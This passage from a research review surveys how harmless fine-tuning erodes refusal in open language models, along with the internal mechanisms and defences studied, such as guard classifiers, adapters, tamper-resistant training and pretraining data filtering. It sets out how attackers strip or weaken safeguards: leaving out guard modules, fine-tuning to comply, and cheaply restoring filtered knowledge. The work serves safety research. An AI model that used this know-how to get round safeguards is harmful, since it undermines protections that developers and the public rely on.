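| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
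| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

A perfect score before the Alpaca training did not predict how well refusal would last. After training that changed all the weights, both models with 256 extra safety examples were easier to attack than the released versions. The safety training method also made little difference, since a Llama model trained with DPO went from 0% to 67% after the same 100 examples.

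Adapters protected refusal well at 100 examples and less well at 5,000. They also changed the models less overall. Full training on 100 examples cut the released Llama's score on MMLU exam questions from 68.6 to 55.0, and 5,000 examples cut it to 28.0, barely better than guessing. With adapters, the scores were 68.2 and 65.3. Guo and colleagues didn't measure how well each method had learned from Alpaca, so the adapters may have preserved refusal partly by learning less.

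Llama's exam scores also complicate the claim that safety is far more fragile than other abilities. Qwen's results support it better. In the Qwen version with 256 safety examples, attack success rose from 0% to 72.4% after fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, while the exam score fell only from 74.0 to 70.9.

### Reading and swapping activations

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds to those numbers. After the last layer, the output layer converts the list into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens applies the output layer early, to the numbers after layer $\ell$, to show which words score highest at that depth. For each harmful request $x$, Guo and colleagues took the highest score among a set of refusal words, $r_\ell(x)$, and the highest among a set of compliance words, $c_\ell(x)$. The refusal margin is $r_\ell(x) - c_\ell(x)$, which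 is positive when the top refusal word scores higher than the top compliance word.

In the safety-trained Llama, the refusal score climbed through the late layers and overtook the compliance score near the output. After the Alpaca training, the refusal score still climbed, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so refusal never overtook it.

Activation patching tests cause and effect by running the same request through two models, copying the activations after one layer from the first model into the second, and letting the second model finish its computation. Guo and colleagues measured what fraction of the difference in refusal margin each copy transferred. Copying the final layer's activations from the safety-trained model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, and copying in the other direction made the safety-trained model's margin negative.

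The experiment can't establish their conclusion that the final layer's computation is the main cause of the change. Only a rescaling step and the output layer come after the final layer, so copying its activations nearly copies the answer, wherever in the network the change arose. If those last two steps were identical in both models, the figure would be exactly 100%. Copying activations at earlier layers had smaller effects. That result is more informative, but each copy covered only one token position, so later layers could still draw on the fine-tuned model's activations for the rest of the request.

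### How sensitive refusal is to the weights

Guo and colleagues' third measurement concerns weights instead of activations. For each harmful request, they calculated the gradient $g_i$ of the log-probability of a refusal with respect to one block of weights, then averaged over $N$ requests:

$$\hat F = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^\top$$

This matrix estimates the Fisher information. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, indicates how strongly refusals respond to a small weight change in the most sensitive direction. In the original Llama, it made up 49% of the sum of the top 64 eigenvalues for refusals, compared with 27% for answers to science questions. Refusals therefore depended on fewer weight directions than the science answers did.

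Extra safety training lowered the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in one weight matrix of the last layer, while the middle layers became even flatter. For science questions, the equivalent increase was only a factor of 1.2. Guo and colleagues interpret this as damage to a narrow route from recognising harm to refusing.

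Some of the change in sharpness may instead be a side effect of gaining and losing refusals. The gradient is roughly proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the target word, and the sharpness is roughly proportional to $(1-p)^2$. Raising $p$ from 0.9 to 0.99 would therefore lower the sharpness about a hundredfold without any change in how the model produces refusals, and lowering $p$ would raise it again. But this doesn't explain why the increase in sharpness was concentrated in the last layers.

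### How easily refusal returns

After training on 100 Alpaca examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to 0%, and after 5,000, 50 were enough. General ability mostly held steady during the repair, although two models lost 11 and 13 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Recovery with so few examples suggests that the models had kept much of what refusal requires. Giving the same ten examples to an instruction-tuned model with no safety training would be a useful control. The repaired models would also need a test of over-refusal.

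Forcing replies to start with "I'm sorry" also helped, without any training. It reduced attack success from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 safety examples and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. The reduction alone is weak evidence that safety features survived, because Qi and colleagues found that even a pretrained model usually continues safely after the opening words of a refusal. But the difference between the two models suggests that the longer safety training had an effect that the Alpaca training didn't remove.

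### Is harm still readable?

A more direct test of whether the features survive is to train a simple classifier on the original model and apply it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned one. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, did this for 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, which came from five families and had 8 to 32 billion weights. Most versions used adapters trained on 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets, with three runs for each pairing of model and dataset, and 18 used full fine-tuning.

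Cao and colleagues read the features at two places. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last token of the chat template, the formatting that follows the request, where the model computes the first word of its answer. At each place they measured how far apart the classifier's scores for harmful and harmless requests were:

$$d' = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\sigma}$$

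$d'$ is the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by $\sigma$, the typical spread within each group. Retention is $d'$ in the fine-tuned model divided by $d'$ in the original, so it is 1 if the classifier separates the groups as well after fine-tuning as before.

Harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. The table compares median retention in those 84 versions with that in the other 54.

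| Measurement | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|
| End of request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Just before the answer | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Just before the answer, classifier retrained | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Just before the answer, classifier for request length | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| End of request, requests from other datasets | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Just before the answer, requests from other datasets | 0.46 | 0.89 |

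The original classifier, applied at the end of the request, distinguished harmful from harmless requests in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. It scored a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen harmless one at least 99.87% of the time.

Just before the answer, the scores of harmful requests had moved towards those of harmless ones, which stayed where they were. In the versions with weaker refusal, the original cut-off missed a median of 39% of harmful requests. A new cut-off would have worked, because the two groups still barely overlapped. A retrained classifier recovered only part of the lost separation, so the training had both rearranged and reduced the information. Some loss at this position is normal, as the result for request length shows, but only the loss for harm was closely related to the change in refusal. Less separation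 remained in versions where harmful compliance had risen more (rank correlation −0.87).

The requests that a model complied with had also drifted furthest. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, they scored a median of 0.39 just before the answer, compared with 0.62 for requests the model still refused. At the end of the request, the ones it complied with scored 0.95.

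The internal change came before most of the rise in harmful compliance. After 25 of the 200 training steps, median retention just before the answer had fallen to 0.50, close to its final 0.45 in the runs that lost refusal, while harmful compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points. That order is consistent with the change causing the loss of refusal, but Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. They also found that models with weakened and intact refusal began to differ between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers, which conflicts with Guo and colleagues' view that the change happens mainly in the last layer.

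### Familiar requests and unfamiliar ones

The near-perfect separation depends partly on the choice of requests. Cao and colleagues took their harmful and harmless examples from different datasets, so a classifier could also use differences in style. The classifier at the end of the request flagged only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from other datasets, even in the original models. Retention on these requests also fell to 0.84 in the versions with weaker refusal. Harmless fine-tuning may therefore somewhat impair recognition of less familiar requests. The damage could be larger for jailbreaks, which Cao and colleagues didn't test.

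Separation just before the answer can't be compared across models either. Five versions of Gemma whose harmful compliance rose by at most 8 points retained only 0.42 to 0.50 of their separation, while versions of Qwen3-32B that lost more of their refusal retained 0.57 to 0.76. The measure ranks fine-tuned versions of one model, but it doesn't replace counting harmful answers.

These results partly resemble the feature distortion theorem. Harmful requests are the unfamiliar inputs here, because the harmless training data contain none. Harm was still detectable in the model at the end of the request, but the computation after that point changed.

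The features did change, though. In the versions with weaker refusal, the activations at the end of a request moved by a median of 0.54 times the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. Most of that movement was in directions that didn't affect the classifier, so a large change in features doesn't by itself show that a model has lost the ability to recognise harm.

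### Evidence that safety features change

The strongest opposing claim is that fine-tuning a text model overwrites both its recognition of harm and its tendency to refuse. Cao and colleagues attribute this claim to Roh and colleagues (2026), who found that audio language models still detected harmful content after training on harmless data but stopped refusing it. For text models, results from the 138 versions contradict the claim about recognition of harm, at least on plain requests.

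In *SaLoRA*, Li, Si and colleagues (2025) did find a loss. Like Cao and colleagues, they trained classifiers on a model's features before fine-tuning and applied them afterwards. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA, accuracy fell by more than 10% in every layer. But they averaged the features over the tokens of a harmful prompt and a safe response together. After fine-tuning, the model is less likely to write such a response, so its features for that text may change even if those for the prompt don't. Accuracy can also fall when all the scores shift past a fixed cut-off, even if the classes remain just as well separated. When Cao and colleagues averaged over the prompt alone, retention was never below 0.90.

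Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tracked the directions that lead a model to refuse. They described these directions by a matrix $B_0$ with $k$ perpendicular columns, found a new set $B_t$ during fine-tuning, and compared the two:

$$\text{Drift} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\,\|B_0^\top B_t\|_*$$

The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ adds up the overlaps between the two sets, so drift is 0 if they span the same directions and 1 if they are completely at right angles. In one run with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, drift reached 0.31 as attack success rose from 7% to 41%. Harmful requests also activated the original directions less strongly.

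This is mostly compatible with Cao and colleagues' results, because the directions are those for refusal, which both groups found had changed. Cao and colleagues found that the refusal direction used in earlier research kept only 43% of its separation in versions with weaker refusal, while the harmfulness direction kept all of it. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri's main analysis also used ten harmful training examples, so it is weaker evidence about harmless training.

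| Study | What it measured | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Scores of refusal and compliance words | 100 harmless examples | Refusal signal remained but compliance exceeded it |
| Cao and colleagues | Harm at the end of the request | 1,600 harmless examples | Separation remained |
| Cao and colleagues | Harm just before the answer | 1,600 harmless examples | Separation shrank as refusal weakened |
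| Li and colleagues | Harm, averaged over request and safe response | LoRA fine-tuning | Accuracy fell by more than 10% |
| Asif and Mohammadi Amiri | Directions that lead to refusal | Mainly ten harmful examples | Directions moved |

### Why a harmless update can reach safety weights

A network has billions of weights, so an update for an unrelated task should be almost at right angles to the few directions that matter for safety. Some defences enforce this by removing any part of the update that lies along those directions. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that such protection may not last, because the direction of training changes as the weights move. Their theory requires three conditions:

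1. **Low-rank sensitivity:** safe behaviour depends strongly on a few weight directions and very little on the others.
2. **Initial orthogonality:** the first updates for the new task barely move along those directions.
3. **Curvature coupling:** as the weights change, the gradient for the new task turns towards those directions.

Two weights are enough to show the effect. Suppose $a$ helps with the new task, $s$ controls safety, both start at zero, and the loss for the new task is $-a + c\,a\,s$. The gradient at the start is $(-1, 0)$, so the first update changes only $a$. But the slope in the $s$ direction is $ca$, which is no longer zero once $a$ has grown. After a short training time $t$, $a$ is about $t$ and $s$ is about $-\tfrac12 ct^2$. If the harm to safety is $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$, it comes to

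$$\tfrac18\,\lambda c^2 t^4$$

Doubling the training time makes the harm 16 times greater.

In a full network, with $g$ as the gradient for the new task at the starting weights $\theta^*$, the weights move by

$$\theta(t)-\theta^* = -t\,g + \frac{t^2}{2}\,\nabla g\,g + O(t^3)$$

The first term has almost no effect on safety because of the second condition. The second term grows with $t^2$ and, by the third condition, points partly along the sensitive directions. The loss of safety grows with the square of the movement along those directions, so it grows with $t^4$. Removing the dangerous part of the first update can't prevent this, so a defence would have to keep correcting the updates during training.

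The fourth-power law is a lower bound for early training only. If the first update overlaps the sensitive directions by a small amount $\varepsilon$ and the coupling has strength $\gamma$, the bound on movement is positive only after a time of about $2\varepsilon/\gamma$. The formula for the loss of safety also leaves out terms that could grow as $t^3$. These could outweigh a $t^4$ term early in training, so the law holds only if they are small.

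Springer and colleagues tested the first condition and found that sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions. Their main experiments scored how much the total weight change overlapped those directions. They didn't measure the coupling, which they considered too computationally demanding, or how harm grew over time. With full fine-tuning, the overlap was usually higher for data that made models more harmful, such as bad medical advice, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship. Not every run made the model less safe. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 at the start and 1.10 after LoRA training on either conversation summaries or mathematics problems.

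Cao and colleagues' checkpoints offer a rough comparison. In runs that lost refusal, harmful compliance had risen by a median of 9 points after 25 steps, 18 after 50, 20 after 100 and 22 after 200. Doubling the training from 25 to 50 steps doubled the rise, far short of a sixteenfold increase. The law therefore can't predict how much refusal a typical fine-tuning run will remove. These results don't refute it, though, because it concerns probabilities rather than counts of harmful answers and may apply only before step 25.

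### Which harmless data do the most damage

Fine-tuning on general instructions weakens refusal much more reliably than fine-tuning on narrow tasks. In the seven main models that Cao and colleagues trained with adapters, the instruction datasets Alpaca and Dolly weakened refusal in all 21 runs and in 18 runs respectively, and a set of coding instructions did so in 15. Mathematics problems and medical exam questions almost never did. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where mathematics problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points.

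One explanation is that later training data do more damage when they resemble the safety data. Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* by building chat models from Llama-2-7B with different sets of safety examples. They ranked 7,774 safety examples by how similar their features were to those of the later training data, then used the 5,000 most similar, a random 5,000 or the 5,000 least similar. Before the later training, the harmfulness score was about 7% in all three cases. After training on Alpaca, it was 44.7% with the most similar examples, 41.3% with random ones and 39.7% with the least similar. After training on conversation summaries, the scores were 39.0%, 36.7% and 35.7%, respectively.

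The differences are small, and with only 1,000 safety examples the random set did worst on Alpaca, at 56.3%. Hsiung and colleagues report that using less similar data gave a reduction of up to 10.33 points, though that gap appeared on Alpaca when they also mixed safety examples into the later training. But the design may understate the effect, because the "most similar" and "least similar" sets each had 5,000 examples from a pool of 7,774, so they shared at least 2,226.

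The amount of safety data mattered at least as much as similarity. After training on Alpaca, the score was 32.3% with all the safety examples and 55.3% with none. The form of the later data also mattered. In the model with all the safety examples, training on 100 Alpaca examples that all asked for lists raised the score to 69.7%, more than twice the score after training on 52,000 varied ones.

Filtering out the most damaging examples gives only partial protection. Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of harmful training data. In the Llama model with 256 safety examples, fine-tuning on the 100 least similar examples still raised attack success to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for 100 random ones. With a second ranking method, the examples ranked safest did more damage than random ones to the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples.

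### Protecting safety features during training

Li and colleagues' SaLoRA prevents an adapter from writing to the features most active on harmful prompts with safe responses. It uses about 300 such pairs to find the 32 strongest directions in each layer's output, which form the columns of a matrix $U$. It then multiplies the adapter's output by

$$C = I - UU^\top$$

which removes any part that lies along those directions. The adapter can still change everything else.

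RefusalGuard leaves all the original weights fixed and learns small edits $\delta$ to the model's activations. Its training objective discourages edits along the refusal directions without forbidding them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\|P\delta\|^2$$

Here $P$ keeps only the part of an edit that lies along the refusal directions, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A third remedy, adaptive sharpness-aware minimization (ASAM), steers training toward weights at which small changes have little effect on the training loss, without singling out any safety features.

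The table compares each remedy with ordinary training in the same study. The SaLoRA and RefusalGuard tests used harmful requests from AdvBench, and the ASAM tests used HEx-PHI. Ability means accuracy on the new task for the first two remedies and the MMLU score for ASAM. All figures are percentages.

| Remedy | Model and later data | Harmful answers, ordinary | Harmful answers, remedy | Ability, ordinary | Ability, remedy |
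|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaLoRA | Llama-2-7B, commonsense questions | 5.8 | 1.4 | 60.5 | 62.3 |
| RefusalGuard | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 36.0 | 3.5 | 81.0 | 79.3 |
| RefusalGuard | Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 35.0 | 4.0 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| ASAM | Llama-3.1-8B, 100 Alpaca examples | 75.4 | 63.3 | 55.0 | 59.6 |
| ASAM | Qwen2.5-7B, 100 Alpaca examples | 63.6 | 32.7 | 69.7 | 73.3 |

The two remedies that target safety features removed a much larger share of the harmful answers than ASAM did. SaLoRA also cut harmful answers from 31.7% to 4.4% when Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on Alpaca. Its commonsense accuracy depended on carefully chosen starting values for the adapter, and without them it was lower than ordinary LoRA's.

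RefusalGuard's advantage is harder to judge because the baseline it was compared with looks unusually unsafe. Asif and Mohammadi Amiri report that ordinary LoRA training on mathematics or medical questions left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with attack success rates of 33% to 39%. Cao and colleagues used LoRA to train the same model on the same two datasets and measured harmful compliance of 0.3% to 1.4%. Both groups' tests included AdvBench, so the training settings or the judges probably account for much of the gap. With Cao and colleagues' settings, RefusalGuard would have had almost no harmful compliance to reduce.

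A better test of the penalty is to vary only its strength. With no penalty, attack success was 41% and the utility score was 78.1%. At $\lambda = 0.1$, attack success fell to 12% and utility to 77.2%. At $\lambda = 0.5$, they fell to 7% and 74.9%. Preserving the refusal directions therefore prevented most of the damage with a small loss of ability.

There is less evidence on whether the protected models resist new attacks. SaLoRA drew its harmful prompts from one part of AdvBench and tested on the rest, so its main test closely resembled the data that defined the protected features. It also tested an optimised suffix on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which resisted the suffix about as well as before fine-tuning. RefusalGuard kept attack success on JailbreakBench at about 4% to 5% after each of the three kinds of harmless training given to Llama. Its tests didn't include harmless prompts that look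 risky, so they don't show whether preserving the refusal directions also preserves or increases over-refusal.

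## Are separate safety modules easier to remove than trained weights?

Someone who holds a model's weights can remove a separate safety module more easily than trained refusals, by running the model without it. A customer of a hosted service can't remove the module, because it runs on the provider's computers, but can weaken the trained refusals if the service offers fine-tuning. Those refusals don't give open models much lasting protection either, since researchers who tampered with 21 open models got harmful answers from every one. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining gives longer-lasting protection, but it doesn't change what a model is willing to do.

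### Six safeguards and three levels of access

Developers can make a model safer in six main ways:

- A guard classifier is a second model that screens requests before the main model receives them, or answers before the user does.
- An activation monitor reads the main model's internal activations and raises an alarm when they resemble those for harmful requests.
- An unmerged adapter is a low-rank adapter trained for safety and kept in its own file, which the operator loads with the model.
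- A merged adapter has the same content, but the developer has added it permanently to the model's weights.
- Full fine-tuning can change any of the weights.
- Changes to pretraining data remove dangerous material, rewrite it or add safety examples before the model is finished.

Guards, monitors and unmerged adapters are separate modules. The other methods produce weight-level safety.

Users also have different levels of access. Most can only send prompts. Customers of a fine-tuning service upload training examples, and the provider trains and runs a copy of the model for them. Users of an open-weight model have its files and can change anything. The table shows what each group can do to each safeguard.

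| Safeguard | Prompts only | Fine-tuning service | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard classifier | Try to get past it | Try to get past it | Leave it out |
| Activation monitor | Try to get past it | Change the activations it reads | Leave it out |
| Unmerged adapter | Try to get past it | Counteract it by training | Leave it out |
| Merged adapter | Try to get past it | Weaken it by training | Weaken it by training |
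| Full fine-tuning | Try to get past it | Weaken it by training | Weaken it by training |
| Filtered pretraining data | Supply the missing facts in the prompt | Teach the missing facts, if the provider allows it | Teach the missing facts |

### What a hosted service keeps out of reach

A provider that hosts a model can keep a guard classifier running whatever its customers do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) cite Anthropic's 2025 report on its "constitutional classifiers" as evidence that guards can greatly reduce the success of prompt-based attacks, though they don't expect guards to stop every attack.

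The guard matters most after a customer has fine-tuned the model. In Guo and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning one Llama model on 100 harmless examples raised its attack success rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. If a guard had stopped 95% of the harmful requests and failed independently of the model, the rate for the whole system would have risen only from 0.3% to 3.8%. Real failures probably overlap, because a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past the guard.

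An activation monitor is more vulnerable because the customer's training changes the activations it reads. Cao and colleagues' results suggest placing the monitor at the end of the request, because after fine-tuning, harm remained easier to detect there than just before the answer.

Changes to pretraining can also help a provider whose customers fine-tune on harmless data. Li and colleagues tested this by inserting safety reflections into pretraining documents about an artificial world of drugs and outcomes. After harmless fine-tuning, a model pretrained on data with the answers to harmful questions filtered out still answered 43.2% of those questions. A model trained on rewritten, cautionary versions of the answers answered 62.0%, and one trained on the filtered data with reflections added answered 2.2%. These were small models in a world with very simple rules, so the size of the gap may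 not carry over to real chat models.

A provider can also retrain and replace a separate guard module without changing the main model, which is useful because new jailbreaks require repeated patching. Mou and colleagues propose something similar for adapters, training an additional one after each round of attack testing.

Guards and monitors also don't change the main model's features, so they can't reduce its ability to reason. An adapter changes the features while it is attached, but detaching it restores the original model. A guard can still block harmless requests, and one built with a new, untrained head may have distorted features of its own.

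### How long refusal lasts in open models

None of these advantages helps if the user has the weights and chooses not to run the module. Safety trained into the weights takes at least some effort to remove. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well it survives nine kinds of tampering in 21 open models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. These included ordinary training on harmless data, deliberately training the model to comply with harmful requests, and altering its activations.

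For each model and each kind of tampering, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result. They scored answers with StrongREJECT, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model complies with a harmful request in a specific and convincing way. They counted a result only if the model had lost no more than a tenth of its score on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Without that limit, some models looked dangerous but had lost most of their ability, such as Qwen3-8B, which fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

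Every model's worst score was above 0.74. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights and no special defence had worst scores between 0.86 and 0.90. Training on harmless data did less damage than deliberate tampering. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score was 0.35 after training on harmless data and 0.85 after tampering.

The pretrained versions of these models never went through the later stages of training, so they can serve as a comparison. If safety training left a lasting barrier, chat models should have stayed safer than pretrained ones after the same tampering. In the Qwen3 family they were only slightly safer, with an average score under deliberate tampering of 0.76 for the 4-billion-weight chat model and 0.84 for its pretrained version. In the Llama 3 family, the chat models ended up slightly more harmful. They refused about as often as the pretrained models but wrote better answers when they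 complied.

Larger models were no safer in a smaller set of tests. Under one kind of tampering, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had released with extra defences. The defences included ReFAT and another form of latent adversarial training, neither of which prevented the damage. CRL, which trains a model to keep its representations of harmful and harmless text apart, reduced the average score after harmless training from 0.35 to 0.26. Under deliberate tampering, the CRL model scored 0.85, the same as the undefended model.

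Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to each of three models. Four left the average harmfulness score under deliberate tampering within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' exam scores from about 0.4 to below 0.1, but tampering still raised harmfulness to at least 0.70. The seventh, TAR, did slightly better on one model.

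Defences worked better against a weaker attacker. In one test, the attacker was limited to 64 training steps, and only 2% of the examples were harmful. After Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster for this case, Qwen3-8B's score was 0.07 instead of 0.56, though Llama-3-8B's fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under the full-strength attack, every model scored at least 0.82 in every setting with either of the two defences tested. A fine-tuning service could impose limits like these by screening its customers' data and restricting how long they train, but the developer of an open model can't.

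### Does merging an adapter help?

Merging a safety adapter prevents users from leaving out its file, but it probably adds little other protection. The layer computes with the same sum, $M = W + BA$, whether or not the developer merges the adapter $BA$ into the original matrix $W$, so both versions give the same answers and are vulnerable to the same jailbreaks.

Merging doesn't slow down later training either. Suppose one user fine-tunes the merged matrix, while another keeps the adapter attached and frozen and fine-tunes $W$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ depends only on the sum of the two parts, so

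$$\nabla_W\,\mathcal{L}(W + BA) = \nabla_M\,\mathcal{L}(M)$$

Each training step therefore changes the sum by the same amount, and the two models stay identical. Some common training settings would create small differences. Weight decay, for example, shrinks the trained weights a little at every step, and it would shrink the adapter's contribution only in the merged model.

The remaining benefit of merging disappears if the original model is public. Mou and colleagues trained their adapters on released Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, so anyone who didn't want the safeguard could download the original. Merging makes more sense for a developer who never releases the version without the safeguard.

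The main experiments in *TamperBench* and *Deep Ignorance* don't compare merged and unmerged copies of the same safeguard. A fair comparison would start with versions that block the same share of attacks and refuse the same share of harmless requests. The experimenter would then measure how much further training each version withstands, with the adapter attached and with it left out. Adding a fully fine-tuned model that starts out equally safe would show whether a broader update lasts longer than a merged adapter. The algebra can't settle that question, because the two safeguards would start from different weights.

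### Training a model to resist tampering

Ordinary safety training never exposes a model to someone who changes its weights. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, added that experience. Their method, TAR, starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard. It repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes a copy for 64 steps, checks how well the safeguard survived, and adjusts the original weights to improve the result. The training minimises

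$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ is the weights after a simulated attack. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is large when the attack has broken the safeguard, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is large when the model has lost ordinary ability, and the two $\lambda$ values set how much each loss counts. Computing exactly how each starting weight affects the weights after an attack may not be feasible, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

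The choice of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ made a large difference. When $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ rewarded the model for maximizing the attacker's prediction errors, the errors rose sharply for the first few steps, but then the attacker recovered. Rewarding the model for maximum uncertainty about hazardous text held the attacker back throughout the simulated attack.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, where random guessing would get 25% right. They averaged the results over as many as 26 attacks, most 500 steps long. The table compares TAR with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representation of hazardous text. The last two columns show accuracy on exam questions about other subjects. All figures are percentages.

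| Subject | Original model | RMU, before and after attacks | TAR, before and after attacks | Other subjects, original | Other subjects, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 31.2 → 64.9 | 28.1 → 35.2 | 67.3 | 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 27.5 → 46.0 | 28.4 → 27.1 | 68.2 | 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 29.5 → 42.2 | 23.6 → 28.6 | 68.2 | 60.7 |

RMU lost most of its effect. TAR kept most of its effect but lowered scores on unrelated subjects by an average of 10.6 points. TAR helped much less with refusal. After five kinds of tampering, the average attack success rate was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% with ordinary refusal training. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

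TAR also protected less reliably against attacks unlike those in its training, including some that updated only a few weights or used learning rates it had not been trained against, though Tamirisa and colleagues repaired specific weaknesses with further training.

Later evaluations of TAR were less favourable. O'Brien and colleagues cite two, by teams led by Xiangyu Qi and Zora Che, which found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and less capable. In *TamperBench*, the released TAR model's worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88. But its exam score before tampering was 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves, the average harmfulness score under deliberate tampering fell from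 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and didn't improve on the other two models.

This gap between original and independent tests is common. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that developers often report that their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other teams attack the same kinds of defence, the best withstand only several hundred steps.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

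O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep models from learning about biological threats by filtering related documents out of the training data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed documents containing at least two terms from a keyword list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version sent flagged documents from the last part of training to a classifier, which could approve the harmless ones.

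The filtered models did no better than chance when they judged each possible answer to a question about the removed subjects separately. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. They then trained the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the removed subjects. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

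Circuit breaking, one of those later safeguards, trains low-rank adapters to make a model's activations for harmful text perpendicular to their original values, so that later layers can't use them. Further training quickly wore away its effect, even when the training text was ordinary encyclopedia articles. Training on the same articles didn't change the filtered models' scores. This is a direct example of a low-rank safeguard that doesn't last, but the study didn't compare it with a fully fine-tuned version.

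A safeguard added after a model has learned something leaves most of that knowledge in the weights, so further training only has to restore access to it. A model trained on filtered data still has to learn the facts, which takes more data. This difference fits the evidence on refusal.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. Filtered models could then answer well, because they could still read and reason about biology. Circuit breaking made models much worse at using the abstract, and combining it with filtering also improved resistance to some other attacks. But no combination held up when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the information in the prompt.

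Filtering may not make refusals last longer either. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for harmful text in general, rather than for text on one technical subject. Those models were not consistently better than unfiltered ones at resisting fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the facts. A willingness to comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge and can develop from almost any text. *Deep Ignorance*, which shows that missing knowledge can be durable, therefore addresses a different problem from *TamperBench*, which shows that refusal is not durable.

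### How expensive is the missing knowledge?

Ten thousand steps is a long test by the standards of this research but takes little computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing O'Brien and colleagues' filtering would cost less than $100 in computing time, assuming the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to train a model.

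O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing power is not the main obstacle and expect data to be harder to get. The study used a relatively harmless dataset and tests, whose creators reported spending over $200,000 on them and on similar material for other subjects. A dataset of dangerous information might require rarer expertise. But nobody has established how good the data would have to be, so the strength of this barrier is uncertain.

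Maiwald and colleagues filtered viral proteins out of the training data for protein sequence models with up to 3 billion weights. This made the larger models worse at tasks involving viruses and had almost no effect on tasks involving other proteins. Further training on the removed data restored the lost performance, at a cost of at most about $80 for the largest model. The computation required rose with model size, from less than 0.04 billion billion operations for the two smallest models to between 14 and 24 billion billion for the largest.

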